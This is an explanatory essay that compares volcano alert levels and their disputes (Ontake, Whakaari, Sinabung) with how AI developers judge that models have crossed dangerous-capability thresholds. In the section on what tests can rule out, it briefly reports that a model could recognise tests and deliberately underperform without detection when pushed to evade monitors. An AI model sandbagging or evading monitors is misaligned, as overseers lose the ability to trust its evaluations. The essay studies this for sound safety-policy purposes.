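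USGS borrowed the terms Advisory, Watch and Warning from the National Weather Service, which ties them to time frames. In definitions that Fearnley found in the USGS archives, a Watch for a windstorm covers events expected in 12 to 48 hours, and a Warning covers events already under way or expected within 36 hours. USGS dropped the times and swapped the order of Advisory and Watch, so an Advisory is less serious than a Watch for volcanoes but more serious for weather. Most of the scientists Fearnley interviewed found the order hard to remember.

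The levels are defined loosely enough that a scientist's attitude to false alarms can decide when the level changes. A scientist who worked with the Alaska observatory described two schools of thought. Some think a clear change in the readings justifies Yellow, and that the observatory has done its job even if nothing follows. Others think scientists know too little about what such changes mean, so they should wait until they are certain that something will happen. Both views fit the definition of Yellow, so two observatories with the same data could act weeks apart.

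Pallister and colleagues point out that a forecast issued too early is more uncertain and can cause unnecessary hardship and economic loss. One issued too late leaves people without enough time to act. Some observatories handle this problem partly in private. A Cascades scientist told Fearnley that the staff step up their own preparations first and raise the public level later, after watching the activity for a while.

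A USGS manager compared Orange to the clutch in a car, because it smooths the transition between Yellow and Red. But Orange covers both unrest and minor eruptions, and Fearnley found that many scientists considered it the most ambiguous level.

### Judgment or numbers

Numerical criteria would remove some of this discretion. They would also save time, since some scientists complained to Fearnley that long debates over the level delay information. The criteria would also leave a record of why the observatory acted, which is useful to staff who may later have to defend the decision.

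Most American volcanologists have avoided fixed thresholds. As one USGS manager put it, "There is no magical threshold at which at some point the volcano erupts." A threshold that suits one volcano may be far too low for another, and a volcano can depart from its past pattern.

When USGS scientists use numbers, they often use an event tree, a diagram that breaks a crisis into successive questions and gives each answer a probability. For example, if they estimate a 50% chance that magma is rising, a 40% chance that rising magma will reach the surface, and a 10% chance that the resulting eruption will be large, the chance of a large eruption is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 2%. The USGS team that helps other countries during volcanic crises uses event trees most. Staff working within the US valued them as a way to organise a discussion, but nobody used one at the Mount St. Helens meeting. Some doubted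 that event trees made the process more objective, since the probabilities often come from expert opinion.

New Zealand's volcanologists have developed the Volcanic Unrest Index, which is less rigid than a fixed criterion but more structured than an open discussion. It has ten parameters, covering earthquakes, ground deformation, and gas and geothermal activity. Scientists score each parameter from 0 (no unrest) to 4 (heightened unrest), using ranges chosen for that volcano or for similar ones, and then combine the scores into one rating. With the index, they can compare present unrest with earlier episodes consistently, and they have to consider every kind of data they have.

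But somebody still has to choose the ranges, and a combined score can hide one alarming reading among several quiet ones. The index also measures how intense the unrest is, not whether an eruption will follow. A caldera could score highly for months and then settle down, while a volcano prone to steam explosions could erupt while its score is low. The monitoring team can consult the index when it sets the alert level, but the index does not determine it.

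Japan relies more on written criteria. The Japan Meteorological Agency publishes a table of them for volcanoes such as Tokachidake, on the northern island of Hokkaido. On 12 September 2026 it raised Tokachidake from level 2 to level 3, explaining in *火山活動の状況（十勝岳）* that strong earthquakes had become more frequent since 17 August while heat activity remained high. The agency warned of large flying rocks within about 3 kilometres of the crater and named the five municipalities where people should observe the restrictions.

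### Ontake, 2014

The agency's staff still have to use judgment when they apply written criteria, as they did at Mount Ontake, a popular hiking peak in central Japan. The criteria for raising Ontake from level 1 to level 2 included a guide value of 50 volcanic earthquakes a day. The agency counted 52 on 10 September 2014 and 85 the next day. It told local authorities about the increase but left the volcano at level 1. The daily counts then fell below 50 again, and the staff saw no clear ground deformation to support the earthquake data.

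Shortly before noon on Saturday 27 September, Ontake erupted while many hikers were near the summit. The eruption killed 58 people, and five more are still missing. It was a steam explosion, in which magma or hot rock heats a pocket of water trapped just below the surface until it bursts. Quanta Magazine notes that such explosions often come without discernible warning, even at volcanoes with many instruments.

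In January 2017 the families of five victims sued, arguing that the agency should have raised the level to 2 and put the area around the crater off limits (The Japan Times, 2017). The case grew to 32 plaintiffs, including people injured in the eruption. According to the judgment published by the Courts of Japan, they based their claim partly on the agency's own criteria, which they said required level 2 once the earthquakes had increased.

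The courts disagreed about the agency's conduct, though neither awarded damages. In July 2022 a district court found that officials had neglected their duty of care by keeping Ontake at level 1 without giving enough weight to data that may have hinted at an eruption. It still dismissed the claim, concluding that entry restrictions would not have taken effect in time even if the agency had raised the level. On 21 October 2024 the Tokyo High Court also dismissed the claim and overturned the finding of neglect, according to the Jiji Press report *Tokyo High Court Rejects Claim over Mt. Ontake Deaths*.

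Under the High Court's test, as summarised by Japan's Ministry of Justice, keeping the level at 1 would have been unlawful only if the decision was markedly unreasonable, given the volcanological knowledge of the time, the purpose of the relevant laws and the nature of the officials' work. The court found that the decision was not markedly unreasonable. This test is much easier to meet than a requirement that the decision be correct, so exceeding the guide value did not by itself oblige the agency to act. The families appealed, and the case was before Japan's Supreme Court in September 2025, according to Particle.news' *Otaki Marks 11 Years Since Mount Ontake Eruption With Memorial*.

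When Ontake erupted, the Japan Meteorological Agency's label for level 1 was "normal", which hikers could easily read as safe. In 2015 the agency replaced the label with a reminder that the mountain is an active volcano. The agency's *火山活動解説資料（令和８年７月）* (2026) lists Ontake at level 1 under the new wording, advises climbers to bring helmets, and warns of sudden bursts of ash inside one of the craters.

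An AI threshold that includes a test score, such as the 50% success rate in Anthropic's first policy, could lead to a similar dispute. This is an inference, but the Ontake case suggests that a developer should state in advance whether reaching the score means the threshold has been crossed or only starts a discussion.

### Costs and people at risk

According to USGS documents, staff should base the level on the volcano's activity. But nearly every USGS volcano scientist in Fearnley's study talked about the role of risk in the decision. Fearnley's main finding was that social and economic risks influence when scientists change a level, even though the official procedure leaves them out.

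Some of these risks come from how other people respond to the alert. At Orange or Red, many airlines reroute flights, which uses extra fuel. Emergency managers may have tied their plans to a level, so a scientist in charge who expects them to overreact may hesitate to issue a Watch. A Watch also required every observatory except Hawaii's to staff its office around the clock and put its normal work on hold.

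Reports from outside can lead an observatory to raise the level. A Cascades scientist said staff might not change the colour if a volcano was "burping" without affecting anyone, but would have to respond if a pilot saw and reported the same activity.

In 1997, for example, the scientist in charge at Long Valley came close to raising the level to Yellow during a period of strong unrest. A women's World Cup downhill ski race was due at nearby Mammoth Mountain later that week. Cancelling the race could have devastated the town if no eruption followed, but failing to warn of a real eruption would have been far worse. The scientist waited a few hours and the activity subsided. The scientist admitted that considerations like the race "inevitably influence what you decide", though it was not the main reason for waiting.

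Other scientists said they would not let such pressures change the level. One in Alaska said the observatory would go to Orange if a volcano warranted it, whatever the economic effect on the observatory's users. Interviews like these can show what scientists think about when they set a level, but not how often the level would have been different without the pressure. In the ski race case, for example, nobody knows what the scientist would have done if the valley had been empty.

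The finding is still credible because so many interviewees volunteered it even though it contradicts the official position. Papale points out that USGS policy is to decide on scientific grounds alone, but accepts that social considerations influence the decision anyway. Volcanologists disagree about whether to make those considerations explicit or to take the choice of level away from scientists.

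Indonesia's alert levels are explicitly based partly on the likely effect on nearby communities, so they need not follow the size of an eruption. Sinabung, a volcano on Sumatra, erupted in August 2010 for the first time in about 1,200 years. *Overview of the eruptions of Sinabung Volcano, 2010 and 2013-present* (2019) describes that eruption as small, with ash plumes up to 5 kilometres in altitude, yet the volcano was at level 4, the highest, until late September.

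On 3 November 2013 a taller column rose about 7 kilometres above the peak, according to The Jakarta Post (2013). This time the authorities raised the volcano only to the second-highest level. They closed the area within 3 kilometres of the crater, and Dell'Amore (2013) reported that the military helped move 1,293 people out of four villages. The most likely reason they didn't use the top level is that few people lived within reach of the danger, although scientists also knew the volcano better than they had in 2010.

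Later that month the authorities did raise the alert to the highest level. Scientific American's *Indonesia Orders Mass Evacuation as Alert Raised on Sumatra Volcano* reported that they widened the evacuation zone to 5 kilometres and ordered 15,000 people to leave. Sinabung had been growing more active for months, so the change may reflect the volcano's behaviour as well as the number of people in its path.

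## How do AI developers decide that a threshold has been reached?

Instruments monitor a volcano day and night, and observatory staff meet when the readings change. An AI developer, by contrast, finds a dangerous ability only if its staff test for it. They decide what to test, how much effort to put into drawing out the model's abilities, and when they have enough evidence, often with a release approaching.

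### From test result to decision

Developers usually start with quick automated tests. They give the model a fixed set of tasks, such as answering virology questions or exploiting known software flaws, and a program scores the results. Staff can repeat these tests on every new version. But the tests measure what a model can do on a computer, which for some dangers is very different from what a person could do with its help.

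Specialists then test the model by hand, which developers call expert red-teaming. A virologist or security researcher tries to get the most dangerous help the model will give, without following a fixed list, and judges how useful that help would be. OpenAI relied on both expert sessions and automated scores when it assessed Astra's skill at cyberattacks.

Outside organisations also test some models before release. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, got access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the model came out. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports mixed changes in biological ability compared with earlier models, but no distinct jump. The testers also found that an early version, with OpenAI's separate filters switched off, rarely refused one kind of dangerous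 request. OpenAI then sent them a version that refused every time. Because a model can change during testing, a developer has to check that results from one version still hold for the version it releases.

Trials with human participants measure potential harm more directly. Researchers give one group access to AI models and another group only the internet, then compare how well the groups do. The difference, called uplift, matters most for thresholds based on how much a model could help someone make a weapon.

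Staff also have to forecast, because a determined user might get more out of a model than the testers did, and a slightly later version might be more capable. Anthropic went further in November 2026, when it included models it had not yet built in judging whether it had reached its threshold for automated research.

Senior staff make the final decision. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had reached a threshold. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. Similarly, a scientist in charge hears from specialists before setting a volcano's alert level. But the scientist's decision mostly imposes costs on others, such as airlines and ski resorts, whereas a chief executive who declares a threshold crossed may delay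 the company's own product.

Outside review could offset that conflict of interest. In February 2026 Anthropic introduced a requirement that independent experts review its published risk reports in certain circumstances, with access to nearly all the details left out of the public versions. Its models did not yet require such a review, but the company was already running pilot reviews.

### What a test can rule out

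Developers can rule out a dangerous ability when a model fails an easy test, because a model with the ability would almost certainly pass. They can conclude that the ability is present when a model passes a hard test, because a model without it would almost certainly fail.

Suppose a developer's staff think there is a 20% chance that a new model could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. They have an easy test that 98% of dangerous models would pass, but so would 80% of harmless ones. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to about 2%. If it passes, the chance is

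0.20 × 0.98 / (0.20 × 0.98 + 0.80 × 0.80) ≈ 0.23,

or 23%, which is barely higher than before. These figures are invented, but they show why a pass on an easy test settles so little. It removes the developer's best argument that the model is safe without providing much evidence that it is dangerous. Once nearly every new model passes, the test no longer helps at all.

Passing a hard test is much more informative than failing one. A model that breaks into a well-defended network without help has demonstrated the ability, but one that fails may have lacked the right tools, enough time or enough computing power. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a similar caution about the company's tests of whether a model behaves as intended, stating that the absence of observed failures in those tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

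A developer therefore needs different tests for different thresholds. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate groups of biological tests for the High and Critical levels. A test too easy to show whether a model has reached High also can't show whether it has reached Critical. A model well past the High threshold may still fail a test hard enough to demonstrate Critical ability.

Unlike a volcano, a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when the company's testers pushed it to evade their monitors.

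### Anthropic's zone of ambiguity

When easy tests stop working, a developer may be unable to tell whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic faced this problem in May 2025, when it could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. It had been able to rule this out for every earlier model. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards even though it had not determined that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

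Anthropic activated the stronger safeguards without proof that the model was dangerous, because it no longer had evidence that the model was safe and its policy treated that as sufficient reason to act. Under such a policy, a developer has to show that a model is below the threshold to keep the weaker safeguards.

Looking back in February 2026, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in which the quick tests support neither a claim of low risk nor a claim of high risk. It considered the science of testing too immature to determine which claim was right.

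Precautionary activation was manageable in this case because, Anthropic says, it could implement ASL-3 on its own without an unreasonable burden on its operations. It doubts it could do the same at higher levels. One security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is not currently possible, according to a RAND report that Anthropic cites. If a developer could not rule out that its model had crossed a threshold requiring that standard, it would be unable to apply the required protection as a precaution.

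Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. But being unable to rule out that a model has reached a threshold is a much better reason for a company to tighten its own safeguards than to ask a whole industry to do the same. Anthropic concluded that its hope had mostly failed because its uncertainty made a weak case to outsiders.

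Volcano alert scales include a level for uncertain danger, so scientists can issue a Watch without claiming that an eruption will happen. A capability threshold is either crossed or not, so developers who act because they cannot rule out a crossing are in effect using an intermediate level that their schemes do not name. Naming that level might make the warning easier for outsiders to understand, though this is an inference from the volcano scales and no developer appears to have tested it.

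### A trial with 153 novices

To get better evidence, Anthropic supported what it described as an extensive wet-lab trial, in which people do hands-on laboratory work. It did not name the trial, but the description fits one published six days earlier in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped to found.

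The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, most of them undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main laboratory techniques. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the web and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 access to the web but no AI models. The models ran without their safety classifiers, which normally block dangerous material.

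Participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks that together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. They had a well-equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions beyond safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI models. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

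The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | With AI models | Web only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Success rate the researchers assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
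| Success rate that experts and skilled forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Almost nobody in either group finished the central tasks. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so AI could have cut a novice's chances by three-quarters or more than doubled them.

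The models did seem to help with parts of the work. People who had them grew cells successfully about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates was statistically significant among those who attended regularly, but not in the full group. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, more people in the AI group than in the other group completed the step. Pooling the results across tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis afterwards because so few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

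Participants often struggled to get accurate help. In the DNA task, the models frequently gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample clean. Participants who used the models most were not clearly more successful at growing cells. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, whereas benchmark questions are written by experts and use the right technical terms.

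Because so few people in the web-only group finished, the trial was too small. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so a non-significant result was likely even if AI had an effect that large. Experts and skilled forecasters had wrongly expected AI to more than double the success rate, and they had overestimated how well people would do without it. This is a reason to be careful when a developer uses expert predictions in place of a trial.

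The tasks were also easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into a single project. But a determined group could have more practice with AI models, better software or a member with relevant training. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

Two newer models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out during the last weeks of the trial, and the researchers gave the AI group access to both. They published the results in February 2026, six months after the final session. The results were informative about mid-2025 models, but a developer deciding whether to release a 2026 model could use them only as a baseline.

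The trial provides a partial check on the ASL-3 decision, because the participants had access to Claude Opus 4. It did not show that the model gave novices a large advantage, but it also did not rule out a roughly two-and-a-half-fold improvement, and there is no agreement on whether that would count as "significant" help. Even a much larger trial could leave a developer uncertain about the threshold if the policy does not state how much uplift is too much. A numerical limit would not end every argument, as the dispute over the earthquake guide value at Ontake showed, but it would give researchers something definite to measure against.

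### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind has tried to deal with the delay between full assessments by setting its alert thresholds low enough to give notice before the next one. In 2025, for example, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but remained below the critical level.

An alert threshold, like a volcanic Advisory, calls attention to a change before the danger has arrived. Neither means that the worst outcome will follow. Mauna Loa spent more than three years at Advisory before its 2022 eruption, and a model could pass an alert threshold without any later version reaching the critical level soon.

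Scientists issue an Advisory when a volcano's activity departs from its normal level, without having to estimate how close it is to erupting. An AI alert threshold, however, depends on the distance to the critical level and how fast models are likely to close that gap. Setting one therefore requires a forecast, which New Zealand's volcanologists deliberately kept out of their alert levels.

The size of the gap between the alert level and the critical level depends on the rate of progress and the time between assessments. On a test where a score of 80 marks the critical level, the alert has to be set at 60 or lower to give a warning in time if scores rise by 5 points a month and full assessments take place every four months. If progress doubles to 10 points a month, the alert has to drop to 40. Many models would set off such a low alert long before they were dangerous, and staff might start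 to take it less seriously.

This calculation also assumes steady progress, but abilities sometimes improve suddenly. In the UK government's hardest test of cyberattack skill, described below, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while OpenAI's next flagship model succeeded in every completed run. An alert based on the share of successful attempts would have given no warning of this jump. More detailed measures, such as how far each attempt got, might have shown progress earlier.

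### OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra

OpenAI initially concluded from expert assessments and a few days of internal testing that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. Although the finding was uncertain, OpenAI immediately paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements.

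At this point OpenAI was in the same position as Anthropic had been with Claude Opus 4. But within a month it declared that Astra met the threshold, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

The later evidence was stronger because a weaker model could not easily have produced it. Astra could not have found unreported flaws by recalling memorised answers, though memorisation could explain its perfect benchmark score. OpenAI reported that, besides the browser attack, Astra had combined several flaws into a working attack on an operating system with extra protection against intruders.

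Testers' findings on GPT-6 Astra differed. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, concluded that attackers using the model could pose a meaningful risk to real-world systems. However, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the abilities the company observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. On Irregular's individual challenges, Astra averaged 100% at finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two models were almost equal at avoiding detection, with Astra at 52% and Sol at 51%.

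OpenAI's threshold refers to hardened systems, so Irregular's finding matters. Both accounts can be correct if the testers used different targets or gave the model different amounts of time and help. "Hardened" has no fixed meaning, much as volcanologists have no number for "heightened" unrest. Irregular's result is that the model failed a hard test, which is weaker evidence than OpenAI's successes. On balance, the evidence favours the Critical rating, but in September most of the supporting evidence came from the company that built the model.

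### What the UK AI Security Institute found

Independent support came three months later. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to find out whether models could break into a well-protected network on their own. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the designers had deliberately left a way in for earlier tests but not for this one. The network took five months to design, build and secure, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

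Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs of the test and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

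The speed of the change was as notable as the result. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier test, which simulated an attack on a small and weakly defended network. Less than eight months later, two models had completed the much harder one.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) summarises the caveats AISI attached to its results. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so the results do not show what an ordinary user could do. The network had automatic protection, but no people or AI systems were responding to the attack. It was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on. One important set of built-in protections was off for technical reasons, and a setup error gave the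 models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

These caveats limit what readers can infer from the test about attacks on real organisations. Active defenders might have noticed an intruder that spent 15 hours on a network. Other test conditions could have made the models look weaker than they are. AISI noted that better supporting software, a bigger budget or human guidance might have improved their results.

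Zero Energy is mainly evidence about one way to meet the threshold, which is carrying out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. The models were given an objective but no method, and they did original research to reach it. The other way is exploiting unknown flaws in many real critical systems, and a test on one small simulated network is much weaker evidence of that. OpenAI's own tests on real software are better evidence. Together, the two sets of results show that Astra clearly crossed the threshold, though neither would settle every part of the definition alone.

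### Why biology is harder to judge

In a cyberattack test, the model can carry out a real attack on a network where it does no harm, and a computer can check whether the model gained control. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, before the public release. In biology, running the dangerous act as a test would be unethical, so researchers infer the danger from harmless substitutes. The biology threshold also concerns what a person could achieve with the model's help, which depends on that person's skill, patience and equipment. Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks to compare two groups totaling 153 people, nearly all of whom failed.

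Test results are also more reliable when the test can be repeated. AISI could rerun the same attack from the same starting position, and a dozen successes in a dozen attempts were unlikely to be luck. A biology trial has to recruit new people each time, and their abilities vary widely. Volcanologists have a similar problem because they cannot rerun an episode of unrest to see whether it would end differently.

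In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers known types. In November, it judged that a more advanced model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. Because the November judgment was that a capability was absent, it depends on tests that a model able to help create a novel weapon would almost certainly pass.

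Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, agreed with Anthropic's conclusion in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that such tests would reveal a step change in advance. The cyber results give some grounds for that doubt. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected Zero Energy to hold out much longer, but the first Astra models it tested broke in.

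## What does a change of level oblige people to do?

American and New Zealand alert levels describe the volcano's condition, and others decide how to respond. Airlines can keep flying the same routes when the Alaska Volcano Observatory changes a volcano from Yellow to Orange. Japanese levels specify the response, so hikers have to stay off the mountain when the Japan Meteorological Agency raises a volcano to level 3. AI thresholds are closer to the Japanese design, because developers say in advance what they will do if a model reaches one.

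### Levels that inform

When an alert level doesn't include instructions, people have to rely on plans made in advance. In Alaska, the Cascades, Hawaii and the Mammoth Lakes area of California, observatory scientists and local agencies have drawn up coordination plans together. According to Fearnley and Beaven, these plans cover the volcano's history and hazards, the landowners and agencies involved, and what each should do in a crisis. At the planning meetings, officials also learn what the scientists mean by each level at that volcano.

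When the level changes, observatory staff telephone the agencies before emailing the written notice. The order of the calls depends on the volcano's activity, the hazards it produces, and who has jurisdiction over the land.

Informal calls can also reach people before the level changes. An American volcano alert is legally a formal warning, and officials told Fearnley and Beaven that this discourages observatories from issuing one until they are more certain. A telephone call has no such legal status. A Forest Service official in the Cascades was frustrated that people in 2004 had debated the wording of a statement when "we just need to know that something has changed".

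Scientists and officials also use the levels differently. The scientists saw a level as a short statement of what the volcano was doing. Officials in busy agencies treated it as a measure of urgency, and one at the National Weather Service said staffing depended on it. Officials could not use the level to settle their hardest questions, such as whether to evacuate a town and where its people would live.

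The response to an alert level depends on local practice, so people can expect the wrong one when they travel. Fearnley and Beaven describe a commercial pilot from Alaska who was flying to Hawaii while Kilauea was at Orange. In Alaska, Orange often meant unrest that could end in an ash eruption, so the pilot expected a diversion or at least an ash advisory. Neither came, and the plane landed normally. Kilauea was already erupting, but with so little ash that only low flying close to the volcano was restricted.

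In New Zealand, as Potter and colleagues described the system in 2017, GNS Science sends alert bulletins to the national civil defence ministry, which forwards them to local authorities. Although the alert scale contains no instructions, the aviation response is close to automatic, unlike any response on the ground. A change of level prompts the weather service and the air-navigation company to issue standard notices, which lead to restrictions on nearby airspace.

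Potter and colleagues strongly advise people who use the volcanic alert level (VAL) not to "simply tie responses to changes in the VAL". For each decision, such as an evacuation, they recommend working out which measurements matter, what the impacts would be, how uncertain the forecast is and how much time the action needs. The observatory has more information on all of these than a single number can convey, and publishes much of it in the bulletins. This is sound advice for an emergency manager who has staff and can ring the observatory, but a tourist booking a boat trip is unlikely to follow it.

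### Whakaari, 2019

Whakaari, also called White Island, is a privately owned volcano about 50 kilometres off New Zealand's coast. In the 2010s, about 25,000 tourists and tour staff visited it each year. On 18 November 2019, GNS Science raised its alert level from 1 to 2. Level 2 means moderate to heightened unrest and is the highest level before an eruption.

The change did not trigger any closures, and tour companies kept taking visitors into the crater. On the afternoon of 9 December the volcano erupted with 47 people on the island. Twenty-two of them died, and many of the survivors had severe burns.

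The alert level described Whakaari accurately. GNS Science had reported the heightened unrest three weeks earlier, and the definition of level 2 mentions the potential for eruption hazards. But somebody still had to decide whether that potential was too great for people to stand inside the crater. Tongariro is in a national park, and the Department of Conservation closed a popular walking track there because of the 2012 eruptions. Whakaari had no park authority, so the decision fell largely to companies that earned money only when the tours ran.

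The courts then had to decide who had been responsible for the visitors' safety. Several tour operators pleaded guilty to health and safety charges. In 2023 a judge also convicted the company that managed the island for its owners. The High Court overturned that conviction in February 2025, more than five years after the eruption, finding that the company had granted access to the island but had not controlled the tours.

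Whakaari had been at level 2 before without a deadly eruption, including earlier in 2019. A rule that stopped the tours at level 2 would have kept everyone off the island on 9 December, but it would also have cancelled many trips that would have ended safely.

### Levels that name an action

Japan attaches such a rule to every step of its scale. The Japan Meteorological Agency's five levels correspond to these instructions, given here in plain words:

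| Level | What people should do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Remember that the volcano is active. |
| 2 | Keep away from the crater. |
| 3 | Keep off the mountain. |
| 4 | Older people and others who need more time leave the threatened communities, and everyone else gets ready. |
| 5 | Everyone leaves the threatened communities. |

The levels rise as the danger extends further from the crater and reaches more people. Local governments carry out the instructions, and mayors have the legal power to order an evacuation. Local governments agree with the agency beforehand on what each level will mean at their volcano, so nobody has to start that discussion during a crisis.

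The disadvantage is that scientists cannot raise the level without also restricting people's movements. At Ontake in 2014, the agency told local authorities that earthquakes had increased but kept the volcano at level 1, so the crater area stayed open. In New Zealand, GNS Science could have raised the level on the same data without closing a path. A scale that names actions can therefore make scientists slower to report unrest, although one case does not show how often this happens.

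On the Caribbean island of Montserrat, the Soufrière Hills volcano began erupting in 1995, and the observatory later divided the threatened part of the island into zones. The alert level determines whether people may live in a zone, may only visit it during the day, or must stay out. This system suits an island with one dangerous volcano and valleys that channel its flows in known directions. Such zones would be much harder to draw for Auckland, where nobody knows where in the volcanic field the next eruption will break out.

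Closing an area also doesn't guarantee that people will stay out. On 25 June 1997, under an earlier version of Montserrat's system, flows of hot gas and rock killed at least 19 people in areas the authorities had told residents to leave. Some had gone back to tend their crops.

### When acting is worth the cost

Whether a rule should close a path or empty a town depends on how likely an eruption is and how much the action costs. Decision analysts use a simple formula for this, often called the cost-loss rule. Let *p* be the probability of an eruption during some period, *C* the cost of acting, and *L* the loss that acting would avoid if the volcano erupted. Without action, the average loss is *p* × *L*. With action, the cost is *C* whether or not an eruption follows. Acting is the cheaper choice on average when

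*C* < *p* × *L*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / *L*.

The following invented figures apply the rule to three actions near the same volcano. Each covers one week. The avoided loss is averaged over small and large eruptions and includes a monetary value for lives saved.

| Action | Cost (*C*) | Loss avoided (*L*) | Act when the weekly chance of eruption exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the crater path | $50,000 | $50 million | 0.1% |
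| Move hospital patients out of town | $2 million | $80 million | 2.5% |
| Evacuate the rest of the town | $40 million | $400 million | 10% |

If the chance of an eruption is 1%, officials should close the path to the crater but take no action in the town. At 4% they should also move the patients, and at 12% they should evacuate everyone. A single alarm could not serve all three decisions. An alarm set at 0.1% would empty the town far too often, while one set at 10% would leave hikers at the crater long after the path should have closed. With several levels, officials can take less disruptive precautions before the more disruptive ones are needed.

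The rule also explains why Potter and colleagues advise against tying every response to the level. Each user has a different ratio of cost to loss, and four or five levels cannot match every ratio. On New Zealand's scale, level 2 covers everything from fairly mild unrest to the last hour before an eruption, so acting at level 2 may be far too late for one decision and too early for another.

The formula assumes that the same people bear the costs and the losses. At Whakaari, the tour companies would have lost ticket sales, while the visitors faced most of the physical danger. If the company running tours to the crater in the example counts only a tenth of the avoided loss as its own, its threshold for closing the path rises from 0.1% to 1%, even when it agrees with the scientists about the probability.

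In a real crisis the probability of an eruption changes from day to day, and an evacuation costs more the longer it lasts. A time-dependent version of the rule therefore compares the cost of keeping people away for one more day with the loss this would avoid in an eruption, multiplied by the chance of an eruption that day. In the invented town, the evacuation costs about $5.7 million a day and avoids a loss of $400 million, so it is worthwhile on any day when the chance of an eruption exceeds about 1.4%. The order must go out before that day because people need time to leave.

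Vesuvius erupted on the morning of 16 December 1631 and killed several thousand people, after days of earthquakes that grew stronger the night before. Suppose the invented town stood at the foot of the volcano and took three days to evacuate, and scientists put the daily chance of an eruption at 1% on 13 December, 2% on the 14th and 5% on the 15th. Officials who waited for the daily chance to pass 1.4% would have ordered the evacuation on the 14th and finished on the 17th, a day after the eruption began. To finish in time, they would have had to anticipate the rise and give the order on the 13th, while the chance was still below the threshold.

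AI developers face a similar delay, since safeguards take time to build and a model can improve while staff are building them.

### What AI thresholds trigger

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections are safeguards against misuse and theft. The company's current policy lists classifiers among them. These are separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Trusted users, such as vetted biologists, can get exemptions. Anthropic also searches for jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request to get around the safeguards. It uses its own testers, pays outsiders who report jailbreaks, and monitors what malicious users are trying.

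Since May 2025, the protections against theft have not had to stop sophisticated insiders, such as an employee working for a foreign government. Anthropic reasoned that the main biological danger at this level comes from large numbers of people getting unrestricted access, which a widely shared jailbreak is more likely to cause than a stolen model.

OpenAI sets different requirements for each kind of danger. The framework it published in 2025 can be summarised as follows:

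| Area | At High | At Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Secure the model, and have safeguards against misuse before release. | Halt further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. |
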